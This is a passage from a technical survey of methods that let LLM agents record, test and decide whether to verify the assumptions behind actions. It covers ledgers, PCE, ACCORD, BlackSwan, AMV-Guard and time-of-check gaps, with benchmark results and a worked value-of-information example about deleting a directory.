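On ALFWorld, Progression of States helps stronger models less, adding 26 points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 13 for Kimi-K3 and 4 for GLM-5.3. This is partly because a model that already succeeds 93 percent of the time has little left to gain. On RCA-100, where raw scores are far from the maximum, the same models gained 14.6, 14.6 and 17.5 points, so the weakest model did not benefit most.

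LongHorizon-Harness also helped a stronger model. On 34 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop workflows, it raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 7 successes to 12. That comparison is loose because the scaffold's agents could use the command line as well as the screen. On 17 game tasks in WeaveBench, it increased Opus 4.7's average score from 0.68 to 0.81 and reduced its token use by a third. Qwen3.7-Plus improved more, from 0.52 to 0.73, but used about three times as many tokens. Ma, Huang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model completes each subtask in fewer attempts, which would reduce the tokens it needs when using a ledger.

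Longer context windows have not removed the problem so far. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 800 questions about histories with conflicting statements, with the full history in the prompt. The model got 200 wrong. A simple program that keeps only the latest statement about each fact answered 98 of those correctly, and 61 of the 98 came from histories of about 262,000 tokens. On LOCA-Bench, Progression of States scored 11 to 16 points higher than the best alternative when the environment's description reached 256,000 tokens.

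Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and none of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well keep track of conflicting statements without an auditor, as both of Murshed's much smaller models did once they could see the years. They would still need dates or times, because if a transcript contains yesterday's directory listing without a time, even a perfect reader has no reason to suspect that the directory has changed.

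## Finding and testing the assumptions behind a planned action

An audit can't test an assumption that the agent never wrote in the ledger. The ledger for `exports_old` has entries about the files' readers and a backup, but none about whether `exports_old` is an ordinary directory. On a Unix system, it could be a symbolic link to a directory stored elsewhere, which could hold reference files that the company's website reads every day.

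None of the agent's checks would reveal this. A plain `ls` follows the link and lists the same 1,140 files, and `df` reports the disk that holds the linked directory. A search for jobs that name `exports_old` finds nothing, because the website uses the directory's real path. The agent could settle every entry in its ledger and then delete live data. Running `ls -ld exports_old` would show the link, but no entry in the ledger gives the agent a reason to run it. The coding agent that deleted 48,218 files in September made the same mistake with Windows junctions.

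A planned action narrows the search for such gaps. An agent planning a deletion on a server could list unknown facts about the server indefinitely, but only a few of them are premises of the deletion, meaning statements that must be true for it to have its intended effect. The quality of the list of premises still depends on how it is produced. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model and a set of rules to propose each action's premises. In unfamiliar settings, the proposals included 92 to 96 percent of the critical premises, but no later step could recover a premise that both had missed.

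### Assumptions in the model's own reasoning

A model often mentions an assumption in passing while it explains a choice. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, collected such remarks from agents that control pairs of simulated household robots. Each robot sees only part of the house, and it can move around or send its partner a message, both of which take time. Their system, PCE, takes its name from its three stages:

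1. The *Planner* goes through the available actions, gives a reason for each, and proposes one. A typical reason for opening a bathroom cabinet is that "you might find something useful here", which is a guess about what the cabinet contains.
2. The *Composer* extracts these guesses and arranges them in a tree. At each branching point an assumption is either true or false, and each path ends in the action that suits that combination. If the reasoning supplies too few assumptions, the Composer proposes more, but only about things that the context already mentions.
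3. The *Evaluator* gives every path a score, and the robot takes the action with the highest one.

The score of a path with assumptions $\mathcal{S}$ and final action $a$ is

$$U(\mathcal{S}, a) = L(\mathcal{S}) \cdot G(a) - \lambda C(a)$$

$L$ is the probability that the assumptions hold, $G$ is how far the action would advance the goal if they do, and $C$ is the cost of the journey or the message. A language model estimates $L$ and $G$, and $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the cost, was 1 in the experiments. The paper's example is a search for food, to which the numbers below are an invented addition:

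| Assumptions | Action | $L$ | $G$ | $C$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is in the living room | Search the living room | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| It is elsewhere, and the partner knows where | Ask the partner | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| It is elsewhere, and the partner doesn't know | Search the bedroom | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.25 |

On C-WAH, a set of ten household episodes, PCE with GPT-4o mini took 42.8 steps on average to reach the goal and sent 1.7 messages per episode, compared with 46.8 steps and 6 messages for the best of four rival systems. With two open models, it also beat the same rival by three or four steps. In TDW-MAT, where robots carry objects to a destination, PCE delivered 87.5 percent of the objects, compared with 81.3 percent for the best rival. Ten episodes are too few to conclude much from a four-step lead, but PCE came first on both benchmarks with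 all three models.

Seo and colleagues also removed one stage at a time. The average rose to 46.8 steps without the tree and to 47.3 without the scores. It was 56.5 when the Composer had to build its tree from the description of the situation, without the Planner's reasoning. This suggests that a model finds more useful assumptions in its own reasoning than in a description of the situation alone.

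The formula sets the gain to zero when the assumptions are false. This suits a robot that loses only time by searching the wrong room, but it doesn't suit the deletion of `exports_old`. If the agent gives "nothing needs these files" a probability of 0.9, deleting them scores almost 0.9 whether a mistake would destroy scratch files or the company's records. The formula would also ignore the penalty of 100 in the Tiger problem.

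### Looking for missing context before each write

PCE works only with what the model thought about. Another approach is to look at the environment again each time the agent proposes a write, an action that changes something. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) first examines why GPT-5 mini failed at tasks, using 30 failed attempts from ALFWorld, the household game, and 30 from AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday applications, such as email and shopping, that an agent operates through code.

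| What went wrong | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained a fact it needed | 11 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| The fact was in the transcript, but the agent overlooked it | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Something else | 9 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The first row contains the unnoticed assumptions. In one case, the user wanted a payment card deleted from all applications, but the agent deleted it from one and never checked whether the others had stored it. The failures in the second row resemble the belief inertia in ALFWorld, where agents kept searching for a knife they had already seen.

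ACCORD intercepts every write. In AppWorld, a program identifies writes from the type of request each function sends. In environments without that information, a language model classifies the functions once. Suppose a user asks the agent to order the items on a checklist in an email, but the cart still contains three other items from earlier browsing. When the agent tries to place the order, ACCORD pauses the action and sends it, along with the transcript and the user's request, to a second model called the grounding agent. The grounding agent may search the transcript and make read-only calls, such as displaying the cart, before it approves or rejects the order. If it rejects the order, ACCORD adds the contents of the cart to the main agent's history, without the grounding agent's opinion, and the main agent tries again.

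ACCORD also adds two instructions to the main agent's prompt, to explore the environment before acting and to inspect content instead of guessing it. The table shows the share of AppWorld tasks completed without and with ACCORD:

| Model | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 63.7% → 78.0% | 42.0% → 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% → 81.5% | 63.1% → 69.8% |

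On ALFWorld, GPT-5 mini went from 77 to 85 successes in 109 tasks, and Qwen3.5-27B from 88 to 96.

Much of this gain came from the two instructions. With the instructions alone, GPT-5 mini completed 60.4 percent of the challenge tasks, so the grounding agent added only 2.2 of the 20.6 points. On the normal tasks, the grounding agent added 6 of the 14.3 points. When Jiang, Qian and colleagues used only the instruction to explore first, the success rate fell slightly. They explain that the agent may have surveyed the environment many steps before it proposes a write that depends on the results.

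They also tested an agent that criticised its own proposed writes without looking at the environment. It completed 40.1 percent of the challenge tasks, compared with 42.0 percent for an agent with no check. It often rejected actions because of its own incorrect assumptions, which it could not correct by reasoning alone.

### Trying to prove the action wrong

A wrong action can pass every check that asks whether it is right. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees. The agent confirms the amount of the bill and the names on the invitation. Both are correct, but one guest had cancelled by message. The paper's procedure, BlackSwan, therefore looks for evidence against each write:

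1. **Expect:** The model states what the proposed write should accomplish, before it makes any new observation.
2. **Suspect:** It lists specific ways in which the write could be wrong. It has to tie each suspicion to a particular element of the code, such as a variable or an argument, and it can't look anything up at this stage.
3. **Test:** It tries to settle each suspicion from the transcript or with actions that only read, and marks it true, false or deferred. "Deferred" means that the evidence can neither confirm nor dismiss it.

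If any suspicion proves true, the model cancels the write and drafts a replacement. Otherwise the write goes ahead. The model lists its suspicions before testing them for the same reason that scientists register hypotheses before collecting data. A model that lists and tests suspicions at the same time tends to list only the ones it can easily dismiss.

For the deletion, the model would expect to free 212 gigabytes by removing files that nobody needs. Its list might look like this:

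| Suspicion | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The path is a link to a directory elsewhere | `ls -ld exports_old` | True |
| A job on another server reads the files | Search the other schedulers | False |
| An auditor opens the files every quarter | No command can settle this | Deferred |

The link would stop the deletion. If the directory turned out to be ordinary, however, the deletion would go ahead with the question about the auditor still open, because deferred suspicions don't block anything. That rule makes sense for doubts that only the action itself can resolve, such as whether the network will fail during a request, but it is a poor rule for an irreversible action whose main risk is something the agent can't look up.

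The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B on AppWorld. The rivals were an agent with no check, ACCORD, and ACE, which gives the agent a playbook of advice from training tasks. The table shows the share of the 417 challenge tasks completed, with the model's extended reasoning on and off:

| Agent | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACE | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD | 63.5% | 55.0% |
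| BlackSwan | 84.7% | 81.5% |

ACCORD's figure is lower than the 69.8 percent in its own paper. The researchers rebuilt ACCORD from its description because its code was not public. Their agent without a check also scored about 5 points lower than the one in the ACCORD paper, and ACCORD improved it by a similar amount, 5.1 points compared with 6.7 in the paper. The rebuilt ACCORD did slightly worse than no check with one other model and considerably worse with another. BlackSwan improved results with all four models on AppWorld, including GLM-5.3-Flash, which rose from 77.5 to 83.5 percent on the challenge tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 38.1 to 50.8 percent. There was little room for improvement on ALFWorld, where the agent already succeeded in 98.8 percent of tasks without a check.

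To find out whether it matters that the model looks for evidence against the write, the researchers also had it list what the write needed to be true. They tested both kinds of list in a written form, fixed in advance, and in an unwritten form that the model kept to its own reasoning while it tested:

| | Written list, fixed before testing | No written list |
|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
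| What must be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Without a written list, asking the model to look for conditions worked as well as asking it to look for errors. Writing the list first added 3.4 points when the model looked for conditions and 8.9 when it looked for errors. A ledger of premises is a written list of what must be true, so this is some evidence that agents should also list errors.

With three of the four models, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as an agent with no check, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It rejected 54.4 percent of the writes it examined, compared with 8.4 percent for ACCORD, whose grounding agent is prompted to approve unless it finds a violation.

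The most common remaining error was omission, where the agent never made a required change. Checking proposed writes is a weak defence against omissions because there is no write to check. BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, and ACCORD left 24.9. BlackSwan also treats declaring a task finished as a write, so it can check for missing changes one last time. At that step it rejected 20.7 percent of attempts that were going to fail and 2.9 percent of those that were going to succeed. ACCORD rejected 1.8 percent of failing attempts and 4.1 percent of successful ones, so its final check was not useful for predicting the result.

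### Declared assumptions that code checks at every step

Once an agent has listed its assumptions, a program can check them continuously. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether agents list the right ones. The agents wrote programs that carried out a task by themselves, without calling a model at each step. The agents were told to write down what their rules relied on, such as how fast things move or what an action achieves, and to add a check for each assumption. At every step, each check returns "confirmed", "contradicted" or nothing. The program raises an alarm when a check has returned "contradicted" at least three times and more often than "confirmed".

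The researchers then changed the environment in ways that the agents had not seen during development, while making sure that the task was still possible. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance. They counted the failure as missed if the program raised an alarm in fewer than half of its test episodes. For comparison, they used a simple rule that raised an alarm when the program's successes fell below half of their usual number. The programs in the table came from Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol:

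| Environment | Failures | Missed by the declared checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Adjusting the capacity of an online service | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld (compiling a daily report) | 28 | 89% | not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program relied on the assumption that reaching a diver adds one to the number on board, and it checked this each time. After a change, the divers swam away from the submarine. It never reached another diver, so the check produced no result and raised no alarm, and rescues fell to zero. The declared assumption was still true, but the program failed because it also relied on an undeclared one, that the submarine could catch a diver.

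The percentages are uncertain because some environments had only a handful of programs, and five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures across all the Seaquest programs. But Codex could usually repair a failing program when asked, even without being told what had changed. Among failing programs whose checks had not triggered, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest and all 92 in the service and AppWorld tasks.

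An added paragraph told the agents that they would be called back only if a check failed. When Codex wrote new programs with this paragraph, its misses fell from 69 to 6 percent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 percent in AppWorld. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time, which none of the earlier ones had done. In AppWorld, where a program can't see whether its report is correct, the new programs compared the answers from independent requests. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed 84 to 100 percent of their failures. When asked instead to record everything, Codex wrote monitors that missed nothing but raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of the unchanged episodes.

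The successful checks tested whether the program was still getting results, so they could reveal a broken assumption that nobody had named. This approach suits a program that rescues divers repeatedly. But an agent that deletes a directory sees the result only after the files are gone, unless it can try the action on a small part first.

### Checks that ordinary code can make

Some assumptions are the same for every action of a given type. A shell command needs a program of that name on the machine, and a file edit needs the text it replaces to be in the file. A developer can write checks for these assumptions once, and the checks then run whether or not the agent thinks of them.

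Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how well such checks work by specifying the correct result of each test action before anything ran. An action can succeed, fail cleanly with an error that the agent can read, or fail silently, which means that it takes effect in the wrong way without any error. The verifier has access to the text of the action and the local environment, such as the installed programs and the current file, but not to the agent's goal.

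The first test used 9,930 shell commands for 482 programs. One fifth were valid, and the rest had a made-up program name, broken syntax or an option that doesn't exist. The verifier used the shell to parse each command without running it, looked up the program, and compared the options with the program's help text.

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
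| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| The same, plus options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but accepting one ambiguous kind of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All the wrong refusals came from checking options, because the verifier had not found every real option in the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only for a syntax error or a missing program, and warning the agent about a doubtful option. After the first use of each program, a check took about 2.5 milliseconds.

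The second test used 640 edits to Python files. If someone adds a line near the top of a file after an agent reads it but before the agent's edit arrives, an edit meant to replace lines 40 to 52 overwrites the wrong lines. In this test, such edits corrupted the file without an error 99.1 percent of the time. Edits that quote the text to replace never changed the wrong place under exact matching, but after the file had changed they succeeded only 17.6 percent of the time and otherwise failed cleanly. Looser matching succeeded 97.7 percent of the time and silently changed the wrong place in the other 2.3 percent.

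Althoubi's method refuses an edit when the match is weak or when two places match almost equally well. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it also refused many good edits. It applied 51 percent of single edits to changed files, while loose matching applied 98 percent. The extra refusals are worthwhile if nobody will review the edit, since an agent can read the file again after a refusal.

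These figures come from artificial errors. Althoubi tested only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, all of them valid, so the results don't show how often current agents make such mistakes. The verifier also can't judge whether an action is wise, and `rm exports_old/*` would pass all its checks. A developer could add a rule that blocks deletions when the path goes through a link. This would have saved the website's files without any help from the agent, but only because the developer had thought of links.

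### The interval between the check and the action

A premise can become false after the agent checks it but before it acts. Over hours or days, the agent can allow for this by noting an entry's age. The last few seconds are harder to handle, because some time always passes between reading a result and acting on it. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging systems that each required at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read data, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on that data being unchanged. In the messaging tasks, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the two calls, mostly while the model worked out what to do next. Combining the two calls into a single tool cut the interval to 0.07 seconds.

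Web pages change on their own within such an interval. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the Forbes homepage, which first displays an article and then loads an advertisement over part of it. An agent that chose its click from the first version can click on the advertisement. They tested ten open-source browser agents on three kinds of change:

- The *layout* moves, as on the Forbes page.
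- The *data* changes. For example, an agent may buy a ticket for up to $600, sees a price of $500, and clicks "buy" after the price has risen to $700.
- Something *expires*, such as a one-time password.

All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that click at screen coordinates failed when the layout moved, much as edits by line number fail when lines shift. Agents that refer to a button by its identity usually handled layout changes, but they still bought the ticket at the new price because the button was still the right one and only the price beside it had changed.

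Jiang, Liu and colleagues added a monitor that records changes to the page while the model plans. Just before the agent acts, the scaffold checks this record and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the interval between checking the page and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It can't eliminate the interval because browsers offer no way to freeze a page while an outside program checks it and clicks.

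To close the gap between the check and the change completely, the system that holds the data has to make them a single step. One way is a *conditional write*. The agent sends its change with a condition, such as "buy this ticket if the price is still $500", and the shop's database tests the condition and records the sale without allowing any other change in between. If the condition is false, the database changes nothing and returns an error. The other way is a *lock*, which the agent takes before its check and releases after its action. No one else can change the data while the agent holds the lock.

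Cursor, which makes the coding agent of the same name, tried both when it had many agents work on one project. The agents shared a file that listed who was doing what, and an agent had to lock the file before claiming a task, so that no two could claim the same one. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without taking it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because most of them were waiting. More instructions about locking didn't help, according to Cursor's second account of the project.

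Cursor then let every agent read the file at any time but made a write fail if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more reliable, and agents spent less time waiting. But the confusion continued and no agent took on big tasks, which Cursor attributes to the lack of structure between the agents. A conditional write can't supply that structure, because it guarantees only that the file hasn't changed since the agent read it. Conditional writes still suit language models better than locks, because the system enforces them for every agent, while a lock depends on every agent using it correctly.

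A file system has no command for "delete this directory if it still contains the same 1,140 files". The agent can come close by deleting only the files named in its listing, which spares anything a colleague has added since. It can also rename the directory first, which Unix does in a single step on the same disk, so that new copies sent to the old path don't end up among the files. The agent then compares the contents with its listing again and deletes them if they match. A program that already had the directory open could still write to it, and the rename could break a job that reads the files, but one command would undo the rename.

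Locks and conditional writes can protect only the premises that the system stores. A database can reject a sale because the price has changed, but file systems don't record that an auditor will want certain files in January.

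## Deciding whether to check, proceed or decline

The agent is assuming that nobody needs the files in `exports_old`, and no system can guarantee that. The agent can delete the directory anyway, look for more evidence first, or decline and leave the disk nearly full. The best choice depends on how doubtful the assumption is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### What makes a check worth its cost

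The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by seeing a result before it chooses. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, by Wang and colleagues, examines when an agent should re-check a stored fact and takes its central principle from Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). A check has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result, however much uncertainty the check removes.

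Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a proof that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected outcome. The proof comes from a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, and Skyrms reports an earlier version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Let $g(k, j)$ be what action $j$ contributes to the expected outcome through the cases where the evidence turns out to be $k$. Then

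$$\sum_k \max_j g(k, j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k, j)$$

An agent that acts without checking must pick one action for all the results the check could have given. An agent that checks first can pick the best action for each result. It may still pick the same action every time, so on average it can't do worse, leaving aside the time and effort the check takes. It does better only if some result that could really occur would change its choice.

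The proof relies on two assumptions that an agent can violate. The first is that the check leaves the world unchanged. Lighting a match to find out whether it is dry, for example, uses up the match. Similarly, opening the exports to inspect them may update their last-access times and erase the evidence of when anyone else read them. The second assumption is that the agent revises its beliefs correctly and acts on them. The ALFWorld agents that saw a knife and kept searching for one did neither, and checking doesn't help an agent like that.

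### Why a safer deletion is the wrong measure

If a check is scored by how much it lowers the risk of the planned action on average, the score is always zero before subtracting the loss from running the check. To use invented numbers, suppose declining has a loss of 1 and a mistaken deletion has a loss of 20. The assumption that nobody needs the files has a 0.1 probability of being false, and a search gives the right answer 90 percent of the time.

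The search confirms the assumption with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The chance that the assumption is false then falls to $0.01 / 0.82 \approx 0.012$. With probability 0.18 the search contradicts the assumption, and the chance that it is false rises to $0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5$. Before the search, the expected loss from deleting is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$. Afterwards it is 0.24 or 10, and the average is

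$$0.82 \times 0.244 + 0.18 \times 10 = 2$$

The reassurance from a good result and the alarm from a bad one cancel exactly. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed action $a$ and any check that leaves the world unchanged. If $b(z)$ is the probability of state $z$, $L(a, z)$ the loss and $o$ the result,

$$\sum_o P(o) \sum_z b(z \mid o)\, L(a, z) = \sum_z b(z)\, L(a, z) \sum_o P(o \mid z) = \sum_z b(z)\, L(a, z)$$

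The score is negative once it also subtracts the resources a check uses, so an agent that checks only when the score is positive never checks.

The correct calculation lets the agent change its decision after seeing the search result. If it declines after a bad result, it loses 1 instead of 10, and its expected loss is $0.82 \times 0.244 + 0.18 \times 1 = 0.38$. Without the search, its best choice is to decline and lose 1. The search therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.62, and the agent should run it if running it adds a loss smaller than that.

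### Three choices for one assumption

Now let the cost of a mistake vary. Call it $\theta$, and let the search cost 0.05. The agent can choose between three expected costs:

- Proceeding costs $0.1\,\theta$.
- Declining costs 1, whether or not the assumption is true, because the disk stays nearly full either way.
- Checking, then proceeding after a good result and declining after a bad one, costs $0.05 + 0.18 \times 1 + 0.01\,\theta = 0.23 + 0.01\,\theta$. The last term covers the 1 percent of cases in which the assumption is false and the search wrongly confirms it.

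Proceeding and checking have the same expected loss when $0.1\,\theta = 0.23 + 0.01\,\theta$, which gives $\theta \approx 2.6$. Checking and declining have the same expected loss when $0.23 + 0.01\,\theta = 1$, which gives $\theta = 77$. The agent should proceed when $\theta$ is below 2.6, check when it is between 2.6 and 77, and decline without checking when it is above 77.

The same steps give the thresholds for other numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that the assumption is false, $r$ the reliability of the check, $c$ its cost, $\kappa$ the cost of declining, and $\pi$ the probability that the check confirms the assumption. If checking is ever worthwhile, the thresholds are

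$$\theta_1 = \frac{c + (1 - \pi)\,\kappa}{p\,r} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_2 = \frac{\pi\,\kappa - c}{p\,(1 - r)}$$

Three ways of clearing the export directory rely on the same assumption but call for different choices. The error costs below are invented:

| Action | Cost of an error | Proceed | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the directory to a holding folder on another disk | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 | Proceed |
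| Delete it, with a backup elsewhere | 20 | 2.00 | 0.43 | 1 | Check first |
| Delete it, with no backup | 500 | 50.00 | 1.05 | 1 | Decline |

The search can't change the decision in the first and last rows, so it would only add 0.05 to the agent's loss. If it contradicts the assumption before the move, the chance of an error is 50 percent, and the expected loss of 0.5 is still better than declining. If it confirms the assumption before the deletion without a backup, the remaining 1.2 percent chance of an error gives an expected loss of 6.1, which is still worse than declining.

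So the need for a check rises with the stakes at first, then disappears as they rise further. If a check never erred, a good result would remove all risk, so the check would stay worthwhile however high the stakes rose, as long as it cost less than 0.9, the expected saving from not having to decline.

A second imperfect check can also make checking worthwhile. Suppose the agent could search the access logs as well, with the same cost and reliability as the first search and with independent errors. If both searches confirm the assumption, the chance that it is false falls to about 0.14 percent. If the agent runs the second search only when the first confirms the assumption, and deletes only when both do, its expected cost is 0.86, compared with 1 for declining, although neither search is worth running alone. Searching the same scheduler twice would not help, because the second search would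 miss any job that the first missed.

### How AMV-Guard applies the rule

Wang and colleagues built this calculation into a scaffold called AMV-Guard, published in October 2026. In their example, an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago can use it unchecked for printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. No score based on the memory alone can separate these cases, because the memory is the same in both.

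AMV-Guard runs between the model that plans and the tools that act, and it examines only actions that change something. It works in four steps:

1. **Find the premises.** A language model and a set of rules taken from the tools' public descriptions each propose what the action relies on. The model's proposals have to refer to a stored memory, an available check or a target of the action. A filter learned from training examples removes proposals that repeatedly proved irrelevant.
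2. **Estimate the chance that each is wrong.** A statistical model uses the age of the memory, its source, the number of entries that support or contradict it, and the stated confidence. A second step corrects the estimates so that they match how often such memories were wrong in the training data.
3. **Choose a check.** Code calculates the value of each affordable check and runs the best one if its value is positive. If no single check is worth its cost, it looks for a worthwhile pair. After each result it updates the probabilities and calculates again.
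4. **Decide.** When no further check is worthwhile, it approves the action or declines. If the evidence makes a premise at least 95 percent likely to be false, it returns the action to the planning model with that evidence, and the model can propose another action.

Without the second step, the gate used the raw confidence figures and approved harmful actions in 65.8 percent of ToolSandbox test cases. With the corrected estimates, it approved none. In development tests, the search for pairs raised the share of safe actions that the gate approved from 17 to 100 percent, but it required about twenty times as many checks.

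The gate is stricter than the three-way rule because it also limits risk directly. In the main experiment, it approved an action only if the expected loss was at most 0.5 and the chance of a loss above 0.5 was at most 5 percent. These limits lower the export directory's thresholds from 2.6 and 77 to 0.5 and 41. The gate would run the search even before moving the files to a holding folder, because the assumption's 10 percent chance of being false exceeds the 5 percent limit.

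### What the gate let through

Wang and colleagues first tested the gate on ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. An agent gathered facts in one session. In some cases, a program then changed a relevant fact, such as a contact's number, without notifying the agent. In others, it changed something irrelevant, changed nothing, or made the available checks noisy or contradictory. The agent then proposed an action from memory, and the gate judged it. The test used 640 cases, repeated three times with different random results for the checks.

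| Policy | Harmful actions approved | Average cost of checks | Cases with an approved action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Run every available check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Static version of the gate | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

The static version had the same premises, probabilities and costs, but chose its checks in advance instead of reconsidering after each result. AMV-Guard spent 33.9 percent less on checks than this version. With two other models as the agent, it saved 42 and 59 percent, but with one of them it also approved an action in fewer cases than the static version.

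Only 44 percent of cases ended in an approved action, but the gate did not necessarily refuse the rest without reason. It approved all of the safe original proposals, which made up about a third of the total. In another 32 percent of cases, the agent finished without an approved action after the gate's feedback, for example because the task was already complete. The remaining 24 percent or so had neither outcome.

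The zero in the harm column counts only harm attributed to the gate. The researchers excluded 40 cases in which the agent had proposed the wrong action from the start, and harm of any kind occurred in 7.0 percent of all episodes. Many of the harms in this test seem to have been minor or reversible. When the agent always proceeded, 68.8 percent of episodes involved some harm and 68.2 percent succeeded, so more than half of the harmful episodes must have succeeded.

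AppWorld, the simulation of everyday applications, was a harder test. The researchers adjusted the probabilities for it but carried over only the decision rule, using one combined premise and one check per action. They ran 100 tasks twice, once with accurate memories and once with outdated ones, and the gate could evaluate 190 of the 200 episodes.

| Policy | Harmful actions approved (of 190) | Tasks completed (of 200) | Average cost of checks |
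|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 36 (18.9%) | 71 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Run every available check | 12 (6.3%) | 22 (11.0%) | 5.60 |
| Static version of the gate | 16 (8.4%) | 61 (30.5%) | 2.66 |
| AMV-Guard | 15 (7.9%) | 56 (28.0%) | 2.09 |

Compared with the static version, AMV-Guard spent 21 percent less on checks, approved one fewer harmful action and completed five fewer tasks. These differences in harm and success are too small to favor either version. Checking everything had a much clearer drawback, as that policy approved only 55 percent of the safe actions and completed fewer than a third as many tasks as an agent with no gate.

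The gate can't assess a premise that the first step misses. In unfamiliar settings, where that step missed 4 to 8 percent of the critical premises, the gate approved harmful actions in 8 to 15 percent of cases. The gate also uses the stated reliability of each check in its calculations, and the researchers set those values themselves in these simulations.

### Ranking beliefs by a score

Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, take a different approach. Their scaffold, EnvProbe, keeps a table of beliefs about the environment and asks at every step which belief most needs checking. It adds four numbers between 0 and 1:

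- how important the belief is to the task
- how directly the planned action depends on it
- how many steps have passed since the last check, divided by ten and capped at 1
- how uncertain the agent says it is

If the highest total passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, it uses a step to look up the true value. Otherwise it carries out the planned action.

For the assumption that nothing reads `exports_old`, the four numbers might be 1, 1, 0.3 and 0.4. They total 2.7 whether the agent plans to move the directory or delete it without a backup, because none of them measures how much harm an error would do. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the size of the loss by changing it while keeping the action and the evidence fixed. Their adaptation of EnvProbe ran a check in every case. AMV-Guard checked in 0, 16 and 63 percent of cases at low, medium and high loss. It approved no harmful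 actions at the high level, but 64 percent of the medium-loss cases ended in a harmful action, so the result depends heavily on where the designer sets the limits.

EnvProbe also never declines. On ToolSandbox, the adapted version spent 2.02 on checks, more than AMV-Guard did, and still approved harmful actions in 49 percent of cases. If an agent cannot decline, it can only look for another way to act when it learns that a premise is false.

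Song and Cai's experiments show that checking can reduce task success. Their agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, in simulated environments where each check used one of a limited number of steps. On tasks that required using tools in the right order, EnvProbe ended with 43.1 percent of its beliefs correct, compared with 31.3 percent for an agent that checked at regular intervals. When Song and Cai removed the agent's stated uncertainty from the score, 48.8 percent of its beliefs were correct, but it had fewer steps left for the task, and task success fell from 20.5 to 8.2 percent.

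Checking did not always improve the beliefs either. In the spatial environments, where objects and routes change by themselves, an agent that never checked finished with 38.7 percent of its beliefs correct, compared with about 34 percent for EnvProbe. This comparison is uncertain because the paper gives two different figures for another policy in the same environments, but it does not support the abstract's claim of a substantial improvement over agents that never check.

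### Giving the model the odds

AMV-Guard's code makes the decision. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) leaves it to the language model, but first gives the model an estimate of how likely each possibility is. The paper begins with a puzzle called Pandora's Box, in which one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent knows the discount $\gamma$. It can open a box to look, which multiplies its eventual reward by $\gamma$, or commit to a box and end the game.

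The best policy is to commit to the most likely box if its probability is above the discount $\gamma$, and otherwise to look inside it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a discount of 0.5, committing at once is worth 0.6 and looking first is worth 0.45. With a discount of 0.9, each look reduces the prize's value by only 10%, so the agent should keep looking until it knows where the prize is, a policy worth 0.86.

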